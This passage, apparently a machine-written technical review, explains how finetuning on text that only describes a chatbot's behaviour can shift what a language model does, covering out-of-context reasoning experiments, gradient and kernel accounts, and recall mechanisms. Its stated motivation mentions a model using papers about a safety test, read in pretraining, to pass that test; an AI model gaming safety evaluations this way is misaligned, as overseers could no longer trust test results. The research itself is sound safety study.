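# Gradient-level explanations of how finetuning on descriptive text changes a language model's behaviour

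## How text that only describes a behaviour can change what a model does

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers shape its behaviour mostly by training it on examples. To make a chatbot answer in German, they train it on many questions followed by German answers. In 2023, two papers reported that a model trained on sentences about how a chatbot behaves sometimes behaves that way itself, although no training text showed the behaviour.

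How this happens remains an open question. On the recall account, the model stores the sentence's content in its weights, then retrieves and applies it while processing a prompt, much as it retrieves the capital of France. On the direct-update account, the weight changes that make the sentence easier to predict also shift the model's tendency to behave as described, without any later recall. The two accounts differ on what a training step does, so the mechanics of training need explaining first.

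### Loss, gradient and log-odds

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The largest model in the 2023 experiments had 175 billion of them. For each token in a training text, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. If the model assigns a probability of 1% to "German" in the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", the loss on that token is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. At a probability of 50% the loss would be about 0.7, and at 100% it would be zero.

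The program then computes the gradient, a vector with one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this update over a very large, general collection of text. Finetuning continues the same procedure on a smaller collection chosen for a purpose.

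Texts in such a collection can bear on a behaviour in two ways. A demonstration shows the behaviour itself, for instance a question and then an answer in German. A description states how a system behaves, or states some other fact, and contains no instance of the behaviour. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, write down a separate loss for each. Let c be a short context that identifies the system or task (the chatbot's name, say), s the text of the description, x a user's question and y the answer that fits the description. Then:

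loss on the description = −log p(s | c)

loss on the demonstration = −log p(y | c, x)

Finetuning on descriptions lowers the first quantity. The training program never computes the second, because it has no y to compute it from. If the second also falls, that is a side effect of lowering the first, and the two accounts explain this side effect differently.

Another useful measure of the change is the log-odds of two responses, which is the logarithm of the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an increase of one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. Log-odds can show changes that are too small to appear in a count of answers. If training raises the probability of a German answer from 0.01% to 0.1%, a hundred test questions will probably yield no German answers before or after training, but the log-odds of a German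 answer against a non-German one rise by 2.3 nats.

### Seven chatbots without examples

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, were motivated by a concern about safety testing. A model might read papers about a safety test during pretraining and then use them to pass the test, even if the test prompt doesn't mention them. The researchers called the ability behind this out-of-context reasoning. By their definition, a model reasons out of context when a training document influences its output on a prompt and the relation between the two takes a sophisticated understanding of both to see. The definition requires only that the document influence the output, although the paper's abstract describes the ability as recalling facts. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a later primer by co-author Evans (2026), instead defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial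 reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context window.

To test the ability, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, and finetuned models on descriptions of them. The main model was the base version of GPT-3-175B, which dates from 2020 and was not trained to follow instructions. The test prompt named a chatbot, gave it an input and left the reply blank, without mentioning the task. The team tested 100 inputs per chatbot and averaged the accuracy over all seven.

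In the first attempt, which failed, the team finetuned GPT-3-175B on 300 identical copies of each description for up to five passes through the data. Accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% without finetuning, and the team attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. They then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin") and checked by hand that no rewording contained an instance of the task. Finetuning on these rewordings, still without demonstrations, raised accuracy to 17%. The team left it to future work to explain why paraphrases matter so much.

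A score of 17% is modest, and because it is an average over seven tasks, complete mastery of just one would contribute 14 points. The paper breaks down the results by task for a more favourable version of the experiment, in which the finetuning data also included descriptions and 50 demonstrations for each of three auxiliary chatbots, so that the model might learn that descriptions predict behaviour. The seven test chatbots still had no demonstrations. In this version, GPT-3-175B's mean accuracy with the standard test prompt was about 37%, distributed as follows.

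| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Replies to any input with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives the international calling code of a country | 60% |
| Narwhal | Gives the sentiment of the input | 10% |
| Kakapo | Extracts the name from the input | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% |
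| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka's perfect score is weak evidence of anything beyond memorisation, since the description contains the required reply word for word. Raccoon and Aardvark are stronger evidence. No description of Aardvark contained any country's code, so the model had to connect a sentence about a chatbot with knowledge from pretraining. Pangolin, the paper's running example, did not work at all in this setting.

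The German descriptions had nevertheless left a trace. In a harder version of the test the prompt referred to a chatbot only by an alias, such as the name of the company behind it, and no training document contained both the alias and the task. The best model averaged only 9% here, but with one particular wording of the prompt GPT-3 models answered in German on most inputs. A further experiment used reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores a model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The team prompted LLaMA-7B, a smaller open model, as Pangolin, and requested film reviews in English. A review earned up to one point for positive sentiment and ten extra points for being in German. Models that had earlier trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote German 88% of the time after 500 steps. Models with the same finetuning data minus those descriptions never found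 the bonus and levelled off at a score of 0.94. Reinforcement learning can only amplify outputs that turn up at least occasionally, so the descriptions had presumably lifted German answers from practically never to now and then. (In the per-task breakdown LLaMA-7B answered in German 9% of the time.)

Even the smallest GPT-3 models could complete a chatbot's description when given an unfamiliar prompt about it. Acting on the description was harder, and larger models did it better. All the models did better when the prompt contained the task description. Mixing ordinary web text into the finetuning data, up to 80% of the total, lowered accuracy only modestly, so the effect did not depend on finetuning only on chatbot descriptions.

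The accuracy figures also depend on what counts as an answer without written-out reasoning. Berglund and colleagues wanted to exclude such reasoning, because a human overseer could read it. They looked through ten outputs per task and found no case of a model reciting the description first. A researcher who later reran the setup with davinci-002, a successor of the original model, found the line harder to draw. Many outputs that had passed as direct answers named the task before doing it, for instance with the words "calling code" ahead of the number. Once those words are on the page, ordinary pretraining knowledge is enough to finish the job, and finetuning need only have supplied the link between a chatbot's name and a phrase. Counting only bare answers halved accuracy, from 34% to 17%. (That this equals the earlier 17% is a coincidence, as the two figures come from different conditions.)

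Adding a few worked examples to the prompt brought the strict score back to roughly its old level, so some of the lost answers may have been formatting failures. But the same follow-up found that accuracy varied from 32% to 50% depending on the prompt's wording, and that more inventive paraphrases, such as poems and mock reports, raised the score on the German task from 0% to 20%. Single percentages from this setup therefore deserve little weight, but the evidence that descriptions had some effect on behaviour is much firmer.

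### Descriptions that conflict with demonstrations

The chatbot data contained nothing that conflicted with the descriptions. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested descriptions against conflicting text. They measured probabilities, whereas the earlier team had counted correct answers.

For their first task, on refusals, they finetuned the open model Llama-2 7B Chat on exchanges in which the assistant helps with broken objects but declines to help with ailing body parts. The helpful replies all began with "Sure" and the refusals with "Sorry". In each of 20 runs, they left a new random selection of four of the 16 body parts and four of the 16 objects out of the demonstrations. A second version of the training data added 200 differently worded descriptions of each held-out item. The descriptions called for advice on two of the four body parts, contrary to the pattern in the demonstrations,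 and for refusal on the other two. The held-out objects were split the same way.

The model that had seen only demonstrations picked up the pattern well. On held-out items its preference between "Sure" and "Sorry" was right 95% of the time, and its median probability for "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts. The experiment then comes down to how far the descriptions move these probabilities. Meinke and Evans define the direction-adjusted effect (DAE) of a description as

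DAE = s · [ log( p_M(y₊ | x) / p_M(y₋ | x) ) − log( p_D(y₊ | x) / p_D(y₋ | x) ) ]

Here x is the item in the question, y₊ is advice and y₋ is refusal. In practice, the comparison used only the first tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". The subscript D marks the model with demonstrations only, and M marks the model with descriptions as well. The first logarithm is the log-odds of advice with the descriptions, and the second is the log-odds without them. The factor s is +1 where the description calls for advice and −1 where it calls for refusal, so a positive DAE means that behaviour moved in the described direction. The sign factor guards against one confound, because a model that had become more likely to give advice on every item would gain on half the items and lose on the other half.

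Averaged over prompts and runs, the effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36. It is small but unlikely to be due to chance. A shift of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or about 1.79. If the probability of "Sure" starts at 1%, the odds go from 1:99 to 1.79:99, which is a probability of about 1.8%. If it starts at 50%, it rises to 64%. Meinke and Evans write that the shift is equivalent to a move from 1% to 3%, but the 3% looks like a slip, because by their own definition that move would take 1.12 nats, which is above the upper end of their interval.

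The second task allowed a comparison of model sizes. Models learned to respond to prompts that gave only a country by writing a short profile of a teacher, beginning with the teacher's gender. In the demonstrations, 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of teachers from African countries were women. Half of the runs swapped the genders. For six countries that never appeared in the demonstrations, descriptions stated that almost all teachers were men, or that almost all were women. For example, the descriptions might state that almost all teachers in Italy were women, while most teachers from France and Spain in the demonstrations were men.

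Every model shifted in the described direction, by between 0.18 and 1.46 nats. A model starting at 20% would go to 23% with the smallest shift and to about 52% with the largest. Meinke and Evans would have expected about 90% from a model that simply followed the descriptions, which would take a shift of about 3.6 nats from 20%. So the demonstrations from neighbouring countries still strongly influenced the answer, even in the most responsive model. Larger models did not consistently show larger effects. Among GPT-3 models, the effect grew only from 0.31 nats at 0.4 billion weights to 0.52 at 175 billion, with a dip in between, and Llama-2 7B showed a larger effect than Llama-2 13B.

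These figures are for unrealised descriptions, meaning descriptions of cases that no demonstration covers. The authors also added realised descriptions, accurate statements about cases that the demonstrations did cover, as evidence that descriptions were worth heeding. This strengthened the effect in every model on the teacher task. On the refusal task the estimate was slightly lower, at 0.42 ± 0.36 nats, but the difference was well within the error.

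A sceptic might suspect something much duller than reasoning. If "Italy" and "female" keep turning up in the same sentence, a prompt with "Italy" in it may make "Female" more likely through word association alone. The descriptions already offered some protection, as about half of them affirmed one gender and half denied the other, so that both words occurred with each country about equally often. Meinke and Evans added four further checks, with these results in nats for unrealised descriptions:

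| Condition | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Prompt names the capital, descriptions name the country | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Prompt names the country, descriptions name only its cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Descriptions use "men" and "women", never "male" or "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
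| Profile gives a name first, then the gender | – | – | – | – | 0.87 | – |

The last check matters because the model must indicate gender through a first name, such as Maria or Juan, before any word for gender appears. The effect usually shrinks under these conditions, in places to almost nothing, but it is always positive and is statistically significant in most cells, a result that matching identical words cannot produce.

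It is less clear whether this amounts to "rudimentary reasoning abilities", as the paper concludes. A model that associates the idea of Italy with the idea of women teachers would pass the city and synonym checks without drawing any inference. The association would have to respect negation, since half the descriptions deny one gender instead of affirming the other, but this is still less demanding than reasoning from a stored statement.

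A third task, on weather reports, gave similar results. The demonstrations for GPT-3-175B covered January to October, with the chance of rain changing steadily from month to month, and one of November and December was described as sunny and the other as rainy. The effect was 0.34 ± 0.17 nats. Here the paper's conversion to probabilities, from 20% to 26%, agrees with its definition of the effect. In a variant where the weather alternated between even and odd years, the descriptions had no measurable effect (−0.01 ± 0.22 over four runs). The model had learned the alternation and continued it into unseen years regardless of the descriptions.

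### Newer models, and the question of when the reasoning happens

Models have improved a lot since 2023, but training on descriptions alone still has weak or uneven effects. Cook and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained only on the instructions for a procedure had negligible to low accuracy, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that training on documents alone shifts preferences, but by amounts that vary widely across six models. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on documents about fictitious characters with two traits each. Both traits were at or near 0% afterwards, but when the models were then finetuned on demonstrations of one trait, the other appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, likewise found that GPT-4o adopted a behaviour more fully when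 trained on demonstrations of it if it had first been trained on descriptions of that behaviour.

It is still unclear how a description comes to influence behaviour. Meinke and Evans named two possibilities. The model may memorise the statement and reason from it silently when prompted, or it may derive a conclusion during finetuning and only retrieve it afterwards. They thought the simplest candidate was a memorised statement that the model recalls partway through its internal computation, but they had no experiment to show this. The direct-update account goes further than the second possibility because it does without a stored conclusion too. Three years later, Evans still allowed for reasoning at either time in the primer. For a question that joins two known facts, Evans assumed that the model reasons in the forward pass, the single computation that leads from the prompt to the next token.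 For some cases in which a model infers a pattern from many separate training examples, Evans allowed that part of the reasoning happens during training. The 2023 experiments on descriptions of behaviour are consistent with reasoning at either time.

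## The direct-update account: how a training step on a description can move behaviour

A language model trained on much of the web can answer in German and can also use the phrase "answers in German" correctly. These two abilities probably share some weights. Suppose that both use one internal representation of German, and that the name "Pangolin" at first has no link to it. Training on the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" lowers the loss on the word "German", and one way to lower it is to strengthen the link from the name to that representation. If the representation also influences the choice of words in a reply, German words become a little more likely whenever a prompt addresses Pangolin, without the model having to retrieve the sentence.

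The strongest version of the direct-update account starts from a result in calculus, that a small training step on one text changes the model's predictions on other texts by an amount that depends on the gradients. It adds the empirical claim that a training step on a description of a behaviour makes that behaviour noticeably more likely.

### The first-order formula

Let x be a prompt addressed to Pangolin, y₊ a German reply and y₋ an English one. The log-odds of the behaviour are

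s(θ) = log [ p(y₊ | x) / p(y₋ | x) ]

where θ is again all the weights. For a long reply, p is a product over many tokens, but the first token is often enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, applies this kind of analysis to the first token alone, because earlier work had found that it largely settles whether a model refuses. Meinke and Evans took the same shortcut when they compared "Sure" with "Sorry".

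Now let L be the loss on the description. One step of plain gradient descent moves the weights by Δθ = −η∇L, where η is the learning rate. Taylor's theorem, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its derivatives there, gives the new log-odds:

s(θ + Δθ) = s(θ) + ⟨∇s, Δθ⟩ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ + …

Here ∇s is the gradient of the log-odds. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. H is the Hessian of s, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how ∇s itself changes as the weights move. Substituting −η∇L for Δθ gives the change in the log-odds:

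Δs = −η⟨∇s, ∇L⟩ + ½ η² ∇Lᵀ H ∇L + …

The first term is the first-order result. Its minus sign is there because training moves against ∇L. With φ as the angle between ∇s and the direction of the step, −∇L, the same term reads

Δs ≈ η · ‖∇s‖ · ‖∇L‖ · cos φ

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. A description therefore makes the behaviour more likely if its step points even slightly the same way as ∇s, and less likely if it points the other way. At a right angle the behaviour stays put, to first order, however much the model learns about the description.

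The approximation fails when the second-order term is no longer small compared with the first-order term. A large learning rate or strong curvature can cause this. It can also happen at a modest learning rate if ∇s and ∇L are almost perpendicular, because the first-order term is then close to zero and the second-order term need not be. This matters here because we should not expect a sentence about a chatbot and a German film review to have nearly parallel gradients.

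The effect also depends on the optimiser. Adam, which is often used for finetuning, rescales each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size and carries over part of earlier steps. Ignoring the carry-over, the first-order term becomes −η⟨∇s, P∇L⟩, where P is a diagonal matrix of the rescaling factors. An estimate based on the plain inner product can therefore have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

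### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights. The description's step direction, −∇L, is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the behaviour's log-odds, ∇s, is (0.5, 0). The first weight affects both the loss on the description and the log-odds of the behaviour. The second affects only the loss, perhaps by helping the model predict the wording of sentences about chatbots.

The inner product is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.3. The two vectors have lengths 1 and 0.5, so the cosine is 0.3 / (1 × 0.5) = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step changes the weights by 0.06 and 0.08. To first order, the loss on the description falls by 0.1 × (0.6² + 0.8²) = 0.1, and the log-odds of the behaviour rise by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 nats.

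Suppose we remove the first component of the step, so that only the second weight moves. The loss on the description still falls by 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064, which is 64% of the earlier fall, but the behaviour doesn't change. A model can therefore learn to predict a description in different ways, with different effects on behaviour, and we can't tell from the loss on the description alone which way it has learned. An experimenter who could remove the shared component in a real model could test whether it matters.

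In the same example, the first-order approximation becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. Suppose the log-odds have a second derivative of −2 along the direction of the step. At a learning rate of 0.1, the second-order term is ½ × 0.01 × (−2) = −0.01, which reduces the predicted rise from 0.03 nats to 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.3, the first-order term is 0.09 and the second-order term is −0.09, so the predicted change is zero.

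### How small steps add up

Real finetuning takes many steps, so the cosine can be far smaller than 0.6. Suppose that both gradients have length 10, that the cosine between ∇s and −∇L is 0.01, and that η is 0.001. Each step then adds

0.001 × 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.001 nats

which no test of the model's answers could detect. After 500 such steps the log-odds have risen by 0.5 nats, close to the 0.58 that Meinke and Evans measured on their refusal task.

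A cosine of 0.01 means the two directions are nearly perpendicular, at an angle of about 89.4 degrees. It is still much larger than the cosines of around 0.00001 typical of random directions in a space of seven billion dimensions, the size of the smaller Llama-2 model. However, the gradients of two unrelated English sentences may overlap more than random directions do, simply because the sentences share grammar and common words. Using log-odds helps with this problem, because a change that makes both replies more likely by the same factor cancels out.

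The sum of 500 equal steps assumes plain gradient descent and a constant gradient, and the second assumption makes the sum too large. With a gradient of length 10, each step should lower the loss on the description by η‖∇L‖² = 0.1 nats, or 50 nats over 500 steps. But the word "German", at an initial probability of 1%, has a starting loss of only 4.6 nats. Long before step 500, the model would predict the word almost perfectly and its gradient would be close to zero.

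A slightly different calculation allows for this. Let p be the probability of "German" in the description and d = log [ p / (1 − p) ] its log-odds against all other words. Then ∇L = −(1 − p)∇d, and the factor (1 − p) is what shrinks as the model learns. It shrinks the change in s and the change in d equally, so their ratio does not depend on it:

Δs / Δd ≈ ⟨∇s, ∇d⟩ / ‖∇d‖² = cos φ · ‖∇s‖ / ‖∇d‖

If ∇s and ∇d stay constant and have equal lengths, and their cosine is 0.01, then s (the behaviour) rises by one hundredth as much as d (the description). Raising the probability of "German" from 1% to 99% increases d by 9.2 nats but s by only 0.09. Further repetitions of the sentence add less and less.

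On these assumptions, reaching half a nat takes more than one training sentence. If the model learned each of several rewordings through largely separate weights, each would contribute its own 0.09 nats, and six would be enough. This might be one reason Berglund and colleagues found a clear effect from 300 rewordings of a description but not from 300 identical copies. Their finding is not strong evidence for the direct-update account, because varied wording might equally well help a model store a fact in a form it can retrieve later.

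### Similarity between texts as a kernel

The inner product of two gradients can also serve as a measure of how similar two texts are to a particular model. A function that takes two inputs and returns their similarity in this way is a kernel. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used one to study how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. They built on a decomposition from *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), which comes from the same kind of Taylor expansion. For the prediction of a single token it is

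Δ log π(x_o) = −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u, y_u) + O(η²)

Here x_u is the training input, y_u is the correct next token, and x_o is the input on which the researchers observe the effect. The vector π lists the model's probabilities for all V tokens in the vocabulary. The model computes them by exponentiating its raw scores, called logits, and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. The last term covers everything that shrinks at least as fast as η².

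- G = π(x_u) − e_y is the gap between the model's prediction and the right answer, where e_y is a list of zeros with a 1 at the correct token. It sets the direction and strength of the push, and it fades as the model learns.
- K is a V × V matrix of inner products between the gradients of the logits at x_o and those at x_u. This is the empirical neural tangent kernel. If its entries are large, a push at x_u has a large effect at x_o.
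- A = I − 1πᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones, keeps the probabilities at x_o adding up to one.

For the log-odds of two tokens a and b, the factor A drops out, because the log-odds are simply the difference between the two logits. What remains is

Δs ≈ −η (e_a − e_b)ᵀ K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u)

This is the first-order formula again, with ⟨∇s, ∇L⟩ split into a similarity and a push. When a description has several tokens, their contributions add up.

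Ren and Sutherland's simplest illustration is a small network that classifies handwritten digits. When it trains on an image of a 4, the probability of the answer "4" rises for other images of 4s, and also somewhat for images of 9s, which look similar. Over many steps, the network comes to give 4s an inflated probability of being 9s, and 9s an inflated probability of being 4s. This happens because the update for the 4 changes weights that the network also uses for 9s. Few people would say that the network recalls a particular 4 when it processes a 9. The direct-update account extends this explanation to descriptions and behaviour.

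In language model experiments closer to the present question, they finetuned Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights and two small Qwen models on 5,000 question-and-answer examples, and regularly measured the probability of other answers to 500 of the same questions. The average log-probability of the trained answers rose from about −130 to −90. Rewordings of those answers, which the models never trained on, also became more likely at first and then less likely. Answers with their words in scrambled order became less likely throughout. Ren and Sutherland explain this by two opposing effects. Training on an answer raises the probability of similar answers, but the probabilities of all answers must add up to one, so the growing probability of the trained answer lowers the others. As G shrinks, the first effect weakens and the second outweighs it.

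By contrast, an answer from elsewhere in the training set kept becoming more probable as a reply to the wrong question, because the models were also training on it as the answer to its own question. Ren and Sutherland offer this as an explanation of some hallucinations. The result shows that content from one training text can carry over into the answer to an unrelated prompt without any inference that would justify it.

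In these models, all answers written by ChatGPT had very similar gradients, however much they differed in meaning. Gradient similarity can evidently reflect style as much as content, which complicates the direct-update account. A description and a demonstration usually differ in style, and for Pangolin also in language, so a shared topic might not be enough to align their gradients. Ren and Sutherland did not test this, since all their training texts were answers to questions.

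### How stable is the kernel?

If the kernel stayed fixed during training, the effects of successive steps would simply add up. The behaviour of the finetuned model could then be calculated from gradients at the pretrained weights. In its simplest version, known as kernel regression, the calculation is

f(x) = K(x, X)ᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

where X is the set of training inputs, Y their labels and x a new input. The prediction is a weighted combination of the training labels in which similar examples count for more. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap among the training examples, so near-copies of one example add little.

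Theorists have shown that the kernel stays almost constant in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and small learning rates. Ren and Sutherland think this may be too strong an assumption for finetuning a language model, so they assume only that the relative influence of one training example on others stays roughly stable. In the digit network, the size of the kernel changed considerably during training, but the ranking of similarities mostly stayed the same. Computing the full kernel of a language model would have taken too much computation, so they estimated a lower bound from changes in the model's predictions, and this was also fairly stable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a later and longer treatment of the same framework, likewise describes the similarity term as relatively stable and the push as gradually changing.

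Other work suggests that the linear approximation can be accurate enough to use. According to *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024), kernel regression with gradients from the pretrained weights has performed about as well as finetuning on some language and vision tasks. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats finetuning as kernel regression when the model stays close to its pretrained weights. It also reports that earlier researchers bounded the difference between the kernel of full finetuning and that of LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. The same researchers found that finetuning followed the kernel only with a meaningful prompt. The approximation may therefore not hold for descriptions, which often lack the chat format in which the behaviour later appears.

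The kernel view also predicts that training effects are symmetric, because the inner product of two gradients is the same in either order. If a small step on a description lowers the loss on a demonstration by some amount, a step on the demonstration with the same learning rate lowers the loss on the description by the same amount, to first order and from the same starting weights. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states this symmetry as a theorem about single steps, and *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) gives a matching equality for finetuning in the linear regime. The symmetry is exact only for losses. Ren and Sutherland point out that effects on probabilities can differ between the two directions, because A and G differ.

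If training on descriptions of Pangolin makes German replies more likely through shared weights, training on German replies from Pangolin should also make the descriptions more likely. A strong effect in one direction and none in the other would suggest that training had gone beyond the range where the first-order formula applies.

### Who has defended the account, and on what grounds

The most explicit published version comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They finetuned models on definitions that linked made-up aliases to famous people, then tested them on questions about the aliases. Under their gradient alignment hypothesis, an update on a definition might also move the answers to related questions towards agreement with it. They suggest that ordinary training may itself align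 the gradients for definitions and related questions. They consider this compatible with retrieval, since alignment could explain why training favours a behaviour while retrieval describes how the weights carry it out.

A less formal version arose in the discussion of another 2024 experiment, which finetuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name. Afterwards the model could often write out the function's definition, which no training text had contained. One commenter argued that this was unsurprising. A pretrained model can already represent a function such as "subtract 176", since it can discuss that function when a user mentions it. At first the meaningless name activates this concept, like every other, only slightly and at random. Each gradient step strengthens the link between the name and the right concept, and pretraining has already supplied the abilities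 that depend on that concept, including describing the function in words.

That experiment went from examples to a definition, the reverse of the Pangolin case, but it is still relevant because the inner product is symmetric. The researchers replied that their models were much more reliable on inputs like those in training than at defining the function. When one of the researchers compared accuracy on inputs outside the training range with accuracy on definitions, the correlation was only about 0.16. If a single concept drove both, the correlation should be stronger, although many of the wrong outputs looked like calculation slips, which would weaken it even if the concept was right.

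The 2023 results offer the account some support. Many weakly aligned steps would add up to small shifts in probability like those that Meinke and Evans measured. The shifts also grew little with the size of the GPT-3 models, which is easier to explain if the effect doesn't depend on a chain of reasoning at the time of the prompt. Larger models did better in the chatbot experiments, which counts against the account, but those tasks also required knowledge that small models may have lacked.

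To explain the same results, the account must cover both specificity and negation. A description of Pangolin should raise the log-odds of German for Pangolin and not for every chatbot, so the shared weights must respond to the name as well as to the concept. Meinke and Evans's direction-adjusted measure captures some of this specificity. Negation is harder to explain, because a sentence denying that a country has many male teachers must push towards "Female" even if the word "female" never appears. The update can do this if it links the country's name to a concept rather than to a word, provided that the model has already combined the denial with the rest of the sentence by the time the loss acts on it.

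None of this rules out recall, since training that stores a fact for later retrieval follows the same gradients. Even in the commenter's account, the name activates a concept when the model processes the prompt, and the reply follows from that concept. Whether this activation counts as recall depends on how much of the description it brings back.

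## The recall account, and what would tell the two apart

The models discussed here are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, each building on what earlier layers computed. On the recall account, training on "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" stores the statement in the weights. When a prompt addresses Pangolin, a layer partway up the stack retrieves "German", and the layers above apply it much as they would apply an instruction in the prompt. Meinke and Evans considered this the simplest possibility, and there is a good case for it. Language models routinely retrieve facts in the middle of a computation and can already switch language on request, so pretraining has supplied all the mechanisms the account needs. A stored statement can also keep its negation, which a bare link between two concepts might lose.

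The recall account also fits findings on paraphrase. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model learned biographies so thoroughly that it predicted the first token of a fact correctly over 99% of the time. After further training on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost none about the other half, even when it had seen each person's biography 1,350 times. Varying the biographies during the original training improved its accuracy on those questions. Berglund and colleagues' 300 rewordings may have worked for the same reason.

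### How a model could store a fact and use it later

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, worked out the recall account in the most detail. They finetuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, on 20 invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". They tested it on implications of those facts, such as what language people speak in John Doe's city. They ranked 20 candidate answers to each question by probability, so a correct answer in first place scores 0 and guessing averages about 9.5. After eight passes through the facts, the correct answers had a mean rank of 0.00, although the model had not trained on any of the implications.

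The paper sorts the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, which transform information at one token, into three groups. Upstream components turn the words "John Doe" into an internal representation of the person. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights and turn "John Doe" into "Tokyo". Downstream components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese", as they did before finetuning. The informative components were mostly feedforward blocks in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the name, and the downstream ones were in late layers at the last token of the prompt. We would expect this order if the model looks up the city and then the language. For Pangolin, the model would look up "German" and then switch language, but Feng and colleagues did not test descriptions of behaviour.

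A different method also found where retrieval happens. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) finetuned four models on made-up facts about films and actors, then ran them with finetuned weights at some tokens and pretrained weights at the others. Using finetuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt nearly restored full performance. With finetuned weights everywhere except those two places, the models almost never had the right co-star among their top five guesses. The models could attach the fact to the actor while reading the name, or look it up just before answering, and sometimes either route alone was enough. This is good evidence that models retrieve finetuned facts when the task is to complete those facts, but it doesn't show whether a described behaviour depends on the same retrieval.

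### A fact, a conclusion or a tendency

Training on a description might store the stated fact, a conclusion already drawn from it, or a changed tendency without any stored proposition. A stored fact is the most versatile, because the model can combine it with other knowledge as a prompt requires. A stored conclusion reduces the computation needed at prompt time, because the model has done the reasoning during training. In a 2023 talk, Evans argued for taking this second possibility seriously. If an answer depended on a hundred separate premises, a model would be very unlikely to retrieve them all in sequence in a single forward pass, so a correct answer would suggest that training had already combined them. He proposed testing this by training one model on "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A implies C", and another on only the first two statements. If the second model has drawn the conclusion,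 its answers and internal representations should resemble the first model's when asked whether A implies C. A difficulty raised in the discussion is that a set of facts has many consequences, and the model may need some signal about which to derive.

The clearest example of a changed tendency comes from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* by Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), who finetuned Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently between a risky and a safe option without labelling the options as risky or safe. They used LoRA on a single layer, then looked at what the trained addition did at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The vectors it added to the model's activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) nearly all lay along the same line. The finetuning therefore did little more than add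 one fixed vector (a steering vector), whatever the text was about. Such a vector pushes the model towards caution or risk without encoding a statement about either.

Wang and colleagues trained on choices, not descriptions, so their result shows only that finetuning can produce a tendency of this kind. Their finetuned models could report that they were risky or safe, but so could models with only a trained steering vector. A model may therefore describe its behaviour correctly without having stored a statement about it. A better test of recall would be to ask the model about an incidental detail in the description, such as the year Pangolin switched to German, which it could not work out from a tendency to write German.

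Ideally, one would read what the weight change contains. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to do this. A weight update was added to the copy, which was then asked to describe what the update had changed. On unseen updates, even with 100 attempts, it produced a correct description for 2% of updates that taught a fact and 16% of those that taught a behaviour. That is too unreliable to settle what a particular update contains. The updates also came from finetuning on questions and answers, so the method remains untried on updates from finetuning on descriptions.

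### Why gradient alignment cannot decide the matter

Suppose researchers measure the gradients and find that a step on the Pangolin description does point towards German replies. This looks like support for the direct-update account, but the recall account predicts it too. Let s be the log-odds of the behaviour, as before, and let Δθ be the total change in the weights from θ₀ to θ₁. Then

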